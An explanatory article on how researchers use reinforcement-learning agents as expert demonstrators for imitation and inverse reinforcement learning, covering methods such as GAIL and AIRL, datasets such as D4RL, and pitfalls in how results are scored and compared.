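# Reinforcement-learning agents as expert demonstrators in imitation and inverse reinforcement learning research

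## What is an RL-trained expert, and why do researchers use one?

An RL-trained expert is an artificial agent that has learned a task by reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Its recorded behaviour then serves as demonstrations for another learning system. Such experts are common in imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, and in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. Both fields exist because many tasks have no reward that anyone can write down, but much of the research uses tasks whose reward is a few lines of code. Researchers train the expert on that reward, withhold the reward from the method under test, and then use it to score the result.

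### States, policies and returns

In the simple video game Catcher, blocks fall down the screen and the player slides a paddle along the bottom. The player earns +1 for each block that touches the paddle and −1 for each block that reaches the ground. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) trained an agent on this reward, recorded eight trajectories of its play, and gave an IRL method the recordings without the reward.

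Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP by its states, actions, distribution over starting states, horizon (the number of steps, possibly infinite), discount factor γ between 0 and 1, transition distribution and reward function. In Catcher, a state records the positions of the paddle and the block, and the actions move the paddle. The transition distribution gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

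A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a catch 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as a catch now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy.

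If a task has few states and its transition probabilities are available, a computer can calculate an optimal policy directly. Value iteration, a standard procedure, repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values converge. Researchers use RL for tasks where they can't do this calculation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly uses its policy to choose an action and receives an observation from the environment, with the aim of finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The algorithm learns from the rewards it samples during this process, over millions of frames in video games.

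### Learning from demonstrations

Catcher's reward can be stated in a sentence, whereas driving is the standard example of a task whose reward is hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of what a driver trades off: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, a mild preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could state a reward for driving well. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A designer might reward it for matching the speed of the traffic, but this reward leaves out the gap to the cars in front and behind. People can often demonstrate a task even when they cannot specify its reward. In a well-known application that the survey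 describes, researchers used IRL to infer a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used those preferences to train a remote-controlled helicopter.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) adopts the strict version of the problem, in which the learner has a fixed set of expert trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more during training, and receives no reward signal. Here, "learner" means the policy or algorithm that works from the demonstrations. The "true reward" is the reward written into the task, and the "learned reward" is the reward a method infers.

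Behavioural cloning, the simplest approach, uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the expert's move from the current screen. Its errors compound. A clone that moves the paddle slightly wrong reaches a position the expert never occupied, where it has no training data, and makes a larger error next. Ho and Ermon note that behavioural cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

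IRL first infers a reward function that explains the recorded behaviour, then uses RL to train a policy on that function. The reward can remain useful when conditions differ from those in the demonstration. If the paddle became slower, for example, a copied policy would mistime its moves, but an agent could retrain on the reward.

### The maximum-entropy model of the expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. The simplest is that the expert always acts optimally, but then a single mistake can rule out the correct reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled real driving and route choices in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They called their data "inherently noisy and imperfect" and replaced strict optimality with a probability distribution over decisions.

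In the later form of the model that Gleave and Toyer present, the expert maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice in a state. It is zero if one action is certain and largest if all actions are equally likely. The policy that maximises this sum is

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the soft value of the action: the reward it brings now plus the expected future reward and entropy. A policy of this form is called soft-optimal. Suppose that in some Catcher position the soft values of moving left, staying put and moving right are 2, 1 and 0. The model gives these moves probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. With values of 4, 2 and 0 the left move would rise to 87%. Costly mistakes are therefore rare under the model and cheap ones common. IRL becomes a maximum-likelihood problem, a search for the reward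 that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

Gleave and Toyer point out that the model gives every set of demonstrations some probability, even one that no interesting reward would make perfectly optimal. This matters for modelling people, who often deviate from the optimum. They also point out that the entropy must be "causal", counting only the randomness of the expert's choices given what it knows at the time. Counting the randomness of the whole trajectory would favour gambles, because an action with an uncertain outcome would earn a bonus for the uncertainty. Many different rewards can still explain the same behaviour.

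Fitting the model can require solving the decision problem again after each change to the candidate reward, which is slow in large tasks. Adversarial imitation learning gets round this by training two networks together. One is the learner's policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a state and action came from the expert or from the learner. Each round runs the policy, trains the discriminator on the new trajectories alongside the expert's, turns the discriminator's output into a reward, and improves the policy on that reward by RL. Ho and Ermon's version, known as GAIL, is after the policy alone. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the reward too. Their method, AIRL, builds on a discriminator of the form

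D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / ( exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s) ),

with f a learned function. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Since the average of −log π is the policy's entropy, the learner is maximising f plus an entropy bonus. That is the maximum-entropy objective with f standing in for the reward. (The full method goes on to split f into a reward and a correction term.)

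### A known reward, deliberately hidden

These methods are meant for tasks without a known reward, and the maximum-entropy model was developed around imperfect human data. Yet researchers routinely test the methods on tasks that have a known reward, with an RL-trained agent as the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues give the usual justification. They train an expert on the true reward but "hide the ground truth reward from the IRL algorithm", which simulates the situation of someone who wants to use RL but would "refrain from manual reward engineering". How faithful the simulation is depends on how closely the agent's demonstrations resemble those the method would be given in practice.

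The most obvious reason to use an RL-trained expert is cost. Tucker and colleagues observe that deep RL needs millions of frames to learn a video game, and that collecting as many human demonstrations "would be slow and prohibitively expensive". A trained agent can produce them for the price of the electricity. Tucker and colleagues gave their learner only eight trajectories, because they wanted a method that could eventually work with scarce human play. But a plentiful supply lets researchers vary the amount of data. In a test on an artificial grid, Abbeel and Ng used up to 100,000 expert trajectories to see how performance grew with the number of demonstrations. In the same paper, a person demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each.

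Artificial experts also make experiments repeatable. Another laboratory can run the same saved agent and draw fresh demonstrations from the same policy. This is hardly possible with a human volunteer, who may no longer be available or may have improved since the original study. Abbeel and Ng averaged their grid results over 20 instances with randomly generated rewards. Each new reward requires a new expert, which a computer can supply without anyone having to retrain people.

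Researchers can also adjust the expert's quality. They can make it a mediocre demonstrator by stopping its training early or mixing random actions into its behavior. Because they know the true reward, they can measure how mediocre it is.

The last of these advantages, the score, is probably the hardest to replace. Researchers can pay for more human demonstrations, but they cannot compute the return on a task whose reward nobody has written. On the grid, Abbeel and Ng plotted the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. They could not do this for the driving styles, which included hitting as many cars as possible, because they had never specified a true reward. Instead, they compared how often the demonstrator and the learned policy collided or occupied each lane, and judged the driving styles qualitatively, with videos for the reader to inspect.

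Arora and Doshi reach a similar conclusion by considering how to measure success. Comparing two reward functions number by number can mislead, because rescaling a reward changes the numbers but not the best behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree can also mislead, because one wrong move in a crucial state may ruin the task. They favour measuring the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, with both values calculated under the true reward. Because this requires knowing the true reward, they accept that the measure is limited to "formative evaluations", meaning tests made while a method is under development.

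A common way to report the comparison is a normalised score:

(learner's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

If a random Catcher player averaged −8, the expert 40 and the learner 28, the learner's normalised score would be 36/48, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the learner matched the expert, which may not play optimally itself.

### Grid-world precursors

The practice is older than deep RL. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". Two of its three algorithms took the expert's entire policy as input, and the third used a finite set of trajectories. One of its test problems was a 5 × 5 grid. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public code replication by Shaz-5, the agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the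 upper-right one, with a 30% chance at each step of moving in a random direction instead. A computer can find the optimal policy exactly on a grid this small, and that policy served as the expert.

Abbeel and Ng scaled this up to a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions. Each region had a 90% chance of carrying no reward and otherwise received a random positive weight. Moves failed 30% of the time. The expert was again the optimal policy, and the learner saw only trajectories sampled from it. The IRL method came close to the expert's performance with a handful of trajectories, while methods that copied actions needed far more.

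Researchers still use exact experts. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a 5 × 5 grid world with the same corner-to-corner task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) learns a reward from the optimal policy of a 16 × 16 grid. The learned reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same pattern up to scale, and a random reward would score about 0). The policies produced by the two rewards chose the same action in 94% of states.

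Larger tasks cannot be solved exactly. Tucker and colleagues report that an Atari game's state contains 28,224 numbers after the usual shrinking of the image, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. Nobody can list all the possible states of either, so researchers use an agent trained by RL instead of an exact solution. The grid-world expert is optimal by construction, which was an assumption of the early algorithms, but a trained agent may not be optimal because its performance depends on its training run.

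### Three claims

Researchers may run an experiment with an RL-trained expert to support any of three claims, and they can present the same table of scores for each.

- The learner imitates this agent. Here the evidence and the claim match well. If the learner's return on Catcher is near the expert's, it has learned to play about as well as that expert from that expert's recordings. Closer imitation, in the sense of making the same moves, calls for a comparison of behaviour as well as of returns.
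- The learner would imitate people. This needs a further premise, that human demonstrations resemble the agent's in whatever respects the method depends on. A person playing Catcher reacts late, overshoots, gets bored, and plays differently from the next person. When Fu and colleagues speak of simulating a task without a reward, the hidden reward reproduces one feature of that situation; the human demonstrator is another, and their expert does not supply it.
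- The method recovered the reward. A high return cannot settle this alone, because the return measures the policy. Ho and Ermon remarked that researchers judge many IRL algorithms by the actions their learned rewards lead to, and Abbeel and Ng said plainly that their own method "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", although its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's. In Catcher, a learned reward for keeping the paddle under the nearest block would produce much the same play as the true reward for catches. The two would come apart if the blocks began to drift sideways as they fell.

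## How are expert demonstrations made from a trained agent?

To make expert demonstrations, a researcher takes a task with a built-in reward, trains an agent on it, picks a saved version of the agent and records some episodes. The researcher often discards part of the recording, then deletes the rewards, gives the rest to the learner and scores the learner on the built-in reward. Most of these steps involve a choice that makes the learner's problem easier or harder, and studies that look alike often choose differently.

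### Choosing a task and training the agent

Many of the tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a library of simulated environments with built-in rewards. The most common ones use the MuJoCo physics simulator and reward a robot for moving forward. The robot has two legs in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, one in Hopper, four in Ant, and a full body with 17 controls in Humanoid. In Adroit, a harder set of tasks, a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen.

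A study's findings can depend on which tasks it uses. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices in adversarial imitation. Regularising the discriminator to keep it from memorising the demonstrations made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but it helped on harder tasks such as Humanoid.

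Three RL algorithms produce most of the experts:

- Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can move the policy, so that a noisy estimate cannot ruin it. Ho and Ermon used it for their experts, as did Fu and colleagues for AIRL.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) enforces a similar limit approximately and is simpler to program.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises the return plus an entropy bonus, and it reuses stored experience, so it usually needs less time in the simulator. Orsini and colleagues used it for their Gym experts.

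Training produces a series of saved policies, called checkpoints. Researchers usually record demonstrations from the last one, but they can also use a partly trained agent. *Reliably compare algorithm performance*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library imitation, uses PPO to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart. The agent's average return over ten episodes was 143.9 after 10,000 training steps, compared with 83.4 for a version trained for only 1,000 steps.

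The choice of checkpoint can affect which method performs better. The same tutorial compares behavioural cloning with DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for states the learner has reached. DAgger performed better in the run shown there. The developers of imitation expect the same result if the reader trains the expert for longer, but say that behavioural cloning is otherwise likely to do better.

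### Recording the episodes

A trained policy usually gives a probability for each action. During recording, the researcher can sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In Catcher, an expert that samples will sometimes drift out of position and then correct itself, so the recording contains examples of recovery. A behavioural clone needs such examples to keep its errors from compounding. But the recording also includes the actions that caused the drift, and the clone needs enough data to average them out. A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state, but its recordings cover fewer states.

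This narrowness can also cause problems in offline RL, which learns from a fixed recording that includes the rewards. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) warn in *D4RL*, a widely used public collection of recorded behaviour, that data from deterministic policies can make some offline RL algorithms diverge. The SAC policies behind D4RL's own locomotion data are stochastic, and according to *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (2023), the recorded actions were sampled from them.

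Researchers must also decide whether to keep every episode or only the good ones. This matters most when the expert's results vary. Ho and Ermon's Humanoid expert had an average return of 9,575 with a standard deviation of 1,751. The average return of 11 randomly recorded episodes would typically differ from the policy's true average by about 530 points. Keeping only the best 11 of a larger number would show the learner a better demonstrator than the agent is. It would also use the true reward to select the data, which is impossible on a task without one.

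The number of episodes strongly affects how methods compare. Ho and Ermon gave their learners between 4 and 25 trajectories of HalfCheetah, each with about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows their results as normalised scores, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

| Trajectories | State-action pairs | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 200 | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| 11 | about 550 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
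| 18 | about 900 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| 25 | about 1,250 | 0.84 | 1.08 |

With four expert trajectories, behavioural cloning did slightly worse than random, while GAIL matched the expert. With 25, most of the gap between them had closed. GAIL needed so little expert data because it also trained in the simulator, where it collected 50,000 state-action pairs in each of 500 rounds, or 25 million in all, whereas behavioural cloning learned only from the expert trajectories. A study that reports results for a single dataset size can therefore favour either method, depending on the size chosen.

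### Thinning the recording

A full episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, but Ho and Ermon thinned their trajectories to about 50 state-action pairs by keeping only every 20th pair. This became a convention. Orsini and colleagues did the same with 11 trajectories per task "to make the tasks harder".

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) objected to thinning demonstrations. They wrote that researchers do it to make the task harder for behavioural cloning, and that it "has little justification from the practical point of view". They used 11 complete trajectories for each Gym task, or up to 11,000 pairs instead of 550. With this data, behavioural cloning and the two more elaborate methods they tested matched or beat the expert on almost all of their tasks.

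This result does not isolate the effect of thinning, because Hussenot and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters and stopping point using the true reward, which would make any method look better. Their experts were also different agents from Ho and Ermon's. But the result does show that behavioural cloning's poor scores in thinned experiments are partly due to the set-up.

The important factor seems to be how much data remains. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) agreed with the objection but kept every 20th pair, following Ho and Ermon. Their source files held a million transitions each, so thinning a whole file would leave 50,000 pairs. Behavioural cloning remained competitive on several tasks. On Ant it averaged 629, against 571 for the demonstrations and 421 for GAIL. It failed on Walker2d, with 220 against 1,107.

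Thinning has some merit. Demonstrations from a trained agent take almost no effort to collect, so a researcher who wants to study scarcity has to create it. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 50 pairs spread over an episode contain more information than 50 in a row. But when a person demonstrates a task, the equipment records every frame, and episodes are scarce. Recording fewer complete episodes would simulate that shortage more faithfully. Behavioural cloning would still suffer from the shortage, though perhaps less than with thinned data.

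### Removing the rewards and scoring the learner

Each entry in a D4RL file contains a state, an action, a reward, the next state and two markers, one for whether the episode reached a terminal state and one for whether it hit the 1,000-step limit. Researchers turn such a file into an imitation problem by deleting or ignoring the rewards. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* does this and uses the true reward only for evaluation.

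The learner then trains, either on the recording alone or with practice in the simulator. Afterwards the researcher runs it for a number of episodes, often 50, and averages the true return. To compare tasks with different reward scales, most studies convert this average to a normalised score, which is the learner's gain over a random policy divided by the expert's gain over the same policy.

In Fu and colleagues' Ant experiment, which gave each method 50 demonstrations, the TRPO expert averaged 1,537.9, a random policy −108.1 and GAIL 1,358.7. GAIL's normalised score is

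(1,358.7 + 108.1) / (1,537.9 + 108.1) = 1,466.8 / 1,646.0 = 0.89.

AIRL's return of 1,238.6 gives 0.82 by the same calculation.

The learner that scored 0.89 might run a little more slowly than the expert in every episode, or match it in nine episodes out of ten and achieve nothing in the tenth. Fu and colleagues report the mean over five runs without a measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell which of these happened. The spread can be large. Ho and Ermon's GAIL learner on Walker2d, trained on four trajectories, averaged 4,878 (a normalised score of 0.73) with a standard deviation of 2,848.

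A learner's normalised score also depends on how good the expert was. On HalfCheetah, random policies averaged −282 in the studies by Ho and Ermon and by Orsini and colleagues, which suggests that the two used the same reward scale. The expert averaged 4,463 in the first study and 8,770 in the second, and D4RL's reference expert has a return of 12,135. The same return of 4,463 would therefore be normalised to 1.00 in the first study, 0.52 in the second and about 0.38 on D4RL's scale.

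Studies differ on what a score of 1 means. Orsini and colleagues define it as the expert's performance, and Hussenot and colleagues as the average return of the recorded demonstrations. D4RL, by Fu and colleagues, multiplies the score by 100 and changes the reference from task to task. A score of 100 is the return of a SAC agent for the locomotion tasks, the return of a hand-designed controller for a simple maze, and an estimate of the maximum possible score for a kitchen robot.

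Learners can also score above 1, the expert's level. The best runs in Orsini and colleagues' first large experiment reached 1.39 on HalfCheetah. Some of this excess can come from measurement. Researchers often switch off the learner's action noise during testing, which Orsini and colleagues found improves its score, so the comparison is uneven if the expert's reference return includes noise. Selection is another cause. Hussenot and colleagues saw behavioural cloning clearly beat its expert at turning a pen. Since cloning only tries to copy the expert, they attributed this to having picked the best of many policies by their true return.

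Some published scores depend on how fast the agent learned as well as how well it finally performed. Orsini and colleagues' main measure averages ten evaluations spread throughout training. On Ant, the highest score in their first experiment was 0.94 by this measure and 1.10 for a fully trained policy.

### Shared datasets and tools

Anyone can follow this procedure from scratch, but many researchers download the result. D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020 for offline RL, did much to standardise the data. A typical D4RL dataset has a million steps. *State Advantage Weighting for Offline RL* (2022) lists five kinds for each MuJoCo task:

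- "random", from a random policy
- "medium", from a SAC agent whose training stopped early
- "medium-replay", the experience that an agent stored on its way to the medium level
- "expert", from a SAC agent trained to completion
- "medium-expert", an equal mixture of medium and expert data

Fu and colleagues recorded the Adroit "expert" sets from a policy that first cloned human demonstrations and then improved through RL, because RL alone has difficulty with these tasks. The trained agent may therefore have kept some human habits. Hussenot and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues used these sets as their expert demonstrations for Adroit.

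D4RL includes human demonstrations and data from hand-written controllers so that the field would not rely mostly on RL-trained agents. It warns that benchmarks made mostly from RL-trained policies "can give a misleading sense of progress". The offline RL algorithms tested in the paper did best on the data from RL-trained policies.

The Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source RL software, has since taken over D4RL. The project's README describes a plan to move the environments to the foundation's robotics library and recreate the datasets in Minari, a library for hosting and downloading recorded behaviour. The reason given in *Announcing Minari* is that earlier collections each needed different code to read them. The first official Minari datasets, recreated from D4RL, came with version 0.3.0 in May 2023, according to the foundation's *Release Notes*.

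The Farama Foundation's *D4RL* page describes the new files as a reproduction based on the same principles and states that not all of them are the same as the originals. Scores on the two versions may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the method. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, still uses the original D4RL medium, medium-replay and medium-expert sets.

The imitation library has a tutorial for people who would rather make their own expert. In a few dozen lines of code, it trains a PPO agent, records 50 episodes, clones the agent, and compares the two. It also runs a permutation test, which many papers omit. The test shuffles the two sets of returns to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. Over ten episodes each, the expert's average return was 138.9 and the clone's was 125.9, and the expert was significantly better by this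 test.

### When everyone downloads the same agent

Sharing trajectories makes results easier to compare across laboratories, because everyone uses the same demonstrations and reference score. If two laboratories instead train their own HalfCheetah experts and one expert earns twice the return of the other, the resulting scores cannot be compared directly.

Using a single trained agent as the expert gives a sample of one. RL training is unstable, and according to the imitation tutorial, another run with a different random seed would probably have produced a somewhat different expert. Researchers usually repeat the learner's training with several seeds and report the variation, but this doesn't measure how the results would vary with another expert. Even Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than half a million learners, describe a single SAC agent as the source of the demonstrations for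 their Gym tasks.

Experts with similar returns can also move differently. Fu and colleagues mention that the best policy for their Ant runs sideways. Another agent might get the same return while facing forwards, and a method that copies one gait well may do worse on the other. If every study uses the same recording, a method's advantage on that gait looks like a general advantage. Years of tuning on that recording would increase the method's advantage on that gait.

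Shared datasets also spread errors. *Value Memory Graph* (2022) notes that newer versions of the D4RL files contain the same transitions as the old ones but correct errors in the metadata, such as wrong termination steps. Many algorithms use the termination marker to decide whether any future reward remains after a step. Everyone who downloaded the earlier version got the same errors, so agreement between their results would not have exposed them.

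A recording also limits which experiments a researcher can run. DAgger needs an expert that can respond to new states, and a test of action noise needs one that can run again with the noise turned off. D4RL includes the parameters of the policies behind its locomotion data, which partly solves this problem. Researchers can use Minari's public generation scripts to get more experts. A laboratory could train five agents with different seeds, record each one, and report how much the learner's score varies between experts.

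## Which studies used RL-trained experts, and what did they report?

Before shared datasets existed, researchers who wanted an RL-trained expert had to train one themselves. The studies that established the practice appeared between 2016 and 2018. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use their tasks and compare newer methods against theirs.

### One paper, three kinds of expert

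*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) used different experts for different tasks. On 64 × 64 grids with randomly generated costs (negative rewards), the expert was an optimal policy computed by value iteration. In a task where an agent moves around a plane, capturing targets of some colours and avoiding others, the expert was a policy trained with RL on the true cost. For motorway driving, the demonstrations came from people who drove aggressively, evasively or close behind other cars.

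The kind of expert determined what Ho and colleagues could measure. In the target game, they compared the true costs of expert and learner. Their stronger method imitated the expert almost perfectly, whether its observations contained 27, 52 or 102 numbers. No cost function was written for the human drivers, so they compared driving statistics. The aggressive driver averaged 158.2 km/h and its learner 147.8, while the evasive driver averaged 149.5 km/h and its learner 110.4. Ho and colleagues considered the learned driving similar to the demonstrations. They may be right, but without a true cost, the evasive learner's shortfall of 39 km/h can't be converted into a share of expert performance.

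Their method looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every cost function in a chosen class, in this case weighted sums of hand-picked features. If the features leave out something that shapes the expert's behaviour, a learner can meet this standard while behaving quite differently. Later that year, Ho and Ermon removed the restriction to such a class with GAIL.

### How GAIL works

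GAIL is based on a policy's occupancy measure ρ(s, a), which counts how often, on average, the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The expected return under any reward r is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure would therefore earn the expert's expected return under any reward, so it would not need to know the true one.

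Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL, and then running RL on the learned reward, amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The meaning of "close" depends on how the IRL step penalises candidate rewards. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert's measure exactly. This is impractical with a finite recording, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action that happens to be missing from it. Allowing only weighted sums of features makes the problem tractable but brings back the earlier restriction. GAIL's penalty makes closeness a matter of Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that a classifier can estimate. The resulting problem is

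min over π, max over D:  E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

Here D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. AIRL uses the opposite convention, with D high for the expert. H is the policy's entropy, and λ sets its weight. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one.

Each round of GAIL's training first updates the discriminator with a gradient step that raises its output, D(s, a), on the learner's state-action pairs and lowers it on the expert's. A TRPO step then updates the policy to reduce its expected total cost, where the cost is log D(s, a).

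If the discriminator gives one action a 90% chance of having come from the learner and another a 10% chance, their costs are log 0.9 (about −0.1) and log 0.1 (about −2.3). The policy shifts towards the second action because its cost is lower. Costs add up over a trajectory, so the policy also learns to reach states where it can keep behaving like the expert. Behavioural cloning gives no such incentive because it fits each action separately.

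If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and so contains no information about the task. For this reason, Fu and colleagues do not count GAIL as a method for recovering rewards.

### GAIL's results

Ho and Ermon trained an expert with TRPO on the true cost for each of nine tasks. Five tasks used the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In a sixth, Reacher, a jointed arm moves its tip to a target. The other three were classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (Mountain Car). They drew datasets of several sizes from each expert, with about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory, and compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two feature-based methods from the earlier paper.

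The table converts their returns to normalised scores for the smallest and largest dataset on each task, leaving out HalfCheetah.

| Task | Trajectories | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 / 10 | 0.29 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Acrobot | 1 / 10 | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Mountain Car | 1 / 10 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 0.82 / 0.98 | −0.61 / 0.89 |
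| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 0.01 / 0.95 | 1.01 / 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 4 / 25 | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 1.02 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 0.13 / 0.59 | 1.07 / 1.08 |

Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the larger robots. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 trajectories. One of the two feature-based methods equalled the expert on Hopper with four trajectories, but both did worse than random on Ant.

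Reacher is the clear exception. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy, while behavioural cloning scored 0.82. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to 0.28. Cloning may do well on Reacher because episodes last only 50 steps, which gives its errors little time to compound.

Some of the scores are less reliable than they appear in the table. For Reacher and the classic problems, the averages cover seven policies trained from different starting points. For the larger robots, they cover 50 episodes, apparently from a single trained policy. Behavioural cloning on Walker2d scored 0.00, 0.89, 0.19 and 0.24 as the dataset grew from 4 to 25 trajectories. More data should not lower the score that much, so random variation between training runs is more likely the cause. GAIL's lead on Humanoid is too large and consistent to be explained by such variation, but its smaller leads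 elsewhere might be.

On the Humanoid task, GAIL collected 75 million state-action pairs in the simulator during training. Ho and Ermon describe the amount of interaction GAIL requires as comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts on the true cost function. GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed but still requires a lot of interaction, which would be hard to collect on a physical robot.

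### AIRL as an imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes, and they tested this in altered mazes and on a partly disabled robot. They also compared AIRL with GAIL and GAN-GCL on a conventional imitation benchmark, giving each method 50 demonstrations from a TRPO expert trained on the true reward. GAN-GCL's discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single state-action pairs.

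These are the normalised scores on three of the four tasks:

| Task | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | AIRL, state-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Swimmer | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

On the fourth, HalfCheetah, AIRL's return was 1,839.8, compared with 1,642.8 for GAIL and 1,811.2 for the expert. Fu and colleagues called the difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible and took it as evidence against Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward first is an inefficient way to imitate. GAN-GCL did badly on every task except Pendulum. Fu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, which is plausible because 50 demonstrations give a trajectory-level discriminator only 50 expert examples.

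The version of AIRL that roughly matched GAIL in Fu and colleagues' benchmark used a reward that depends on both state and action. By their own analysis, such a reward tends to encode which actions the expert prefers under the original physics, so they recommend a state-only version for learning portable rewards. That version scored lower on all four tasks and returned only 891.9 on HalfCheetah. Parity with GAIL is therefore good evidence that AIRL can imitate, but it reveals little about the reward AIRL learned.

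Fu and colleagues acknowledged that one could in a sense regard the benchmark as "testing on the training set", and wrote that they used it to match earlier work. The learner trains and is tested in the simulator that produced the demonstrations, with the same robot and physics, so a learner that has only copied the expert's gait can score as well as one that has learned the goal.

### Video games and an informative failure

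By 2018, RL agents trained on the true reward outperformed humans on about 70% of Atari games, but no IRL method had reached human level on them. To narrow this gap, Tucker and colleagues trained experts with PPO on Catcher and on Enduro, an Atari racing game, and gave their learner eight trajectories from each.

They first adapted AIRL to images by giving it convolutional networks, the standard kind for processing pictures. This version scored some points on Catcher but did no better than random on Atari. They then made three changes:

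- They trained the discriminator on play from several recent versions of the policy, because the latest 1,024 steps alone were too few.
- They rescaled the learned reward after each update to keep its average and spread constant.
- In some runs, they compressed each image into a short list of numbers before passing it to the discriminator.

On Catcher, the best variants played about as well as the expert, although results varied widely. Most of the improvement came from the larger discriminator dataset. On Enduro, the unmodified method scored zero, the same as a random policy. The improved variants learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but they kept hitting other cars and scored far below the expert's total of over 400 points.

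Tucker and colleagues also used the expert to look for the cause. They generated new trajectories with it and measured how often the discriminator misclassified them as the learner's. Ideally, this rate would be about half. A higher rate means the discriminator has memorised the original recordings and rejects other play, even from the same expert. The rate fell sharply when they enlarged the discriminator's dataset. On Enduro, compressing the images reduced it further, but dataset size had more effect on how well the policy played. Overfitting therefore contributed to the problem but probably wasn't the only cause.

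The failure on Enduro is informative because the conditions were so favourable. When a method fails on human demonstrations, the players may have been inconsistent or may have used information that the learner could not see. On Enduro, the demonstrator was a single program with a fixed policy and a high score. PPO had already found a 400-point policy when given the true reward, and the learner also used PPO. The most likely causes are therefore the learned reward, the instability of training a policy on a reward that keeps changing, or the small number of demonstrations. Tucker and colleagues did not report whether more than eight demonstrations would have helped.

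### Experts in 2026: trained, human and computed

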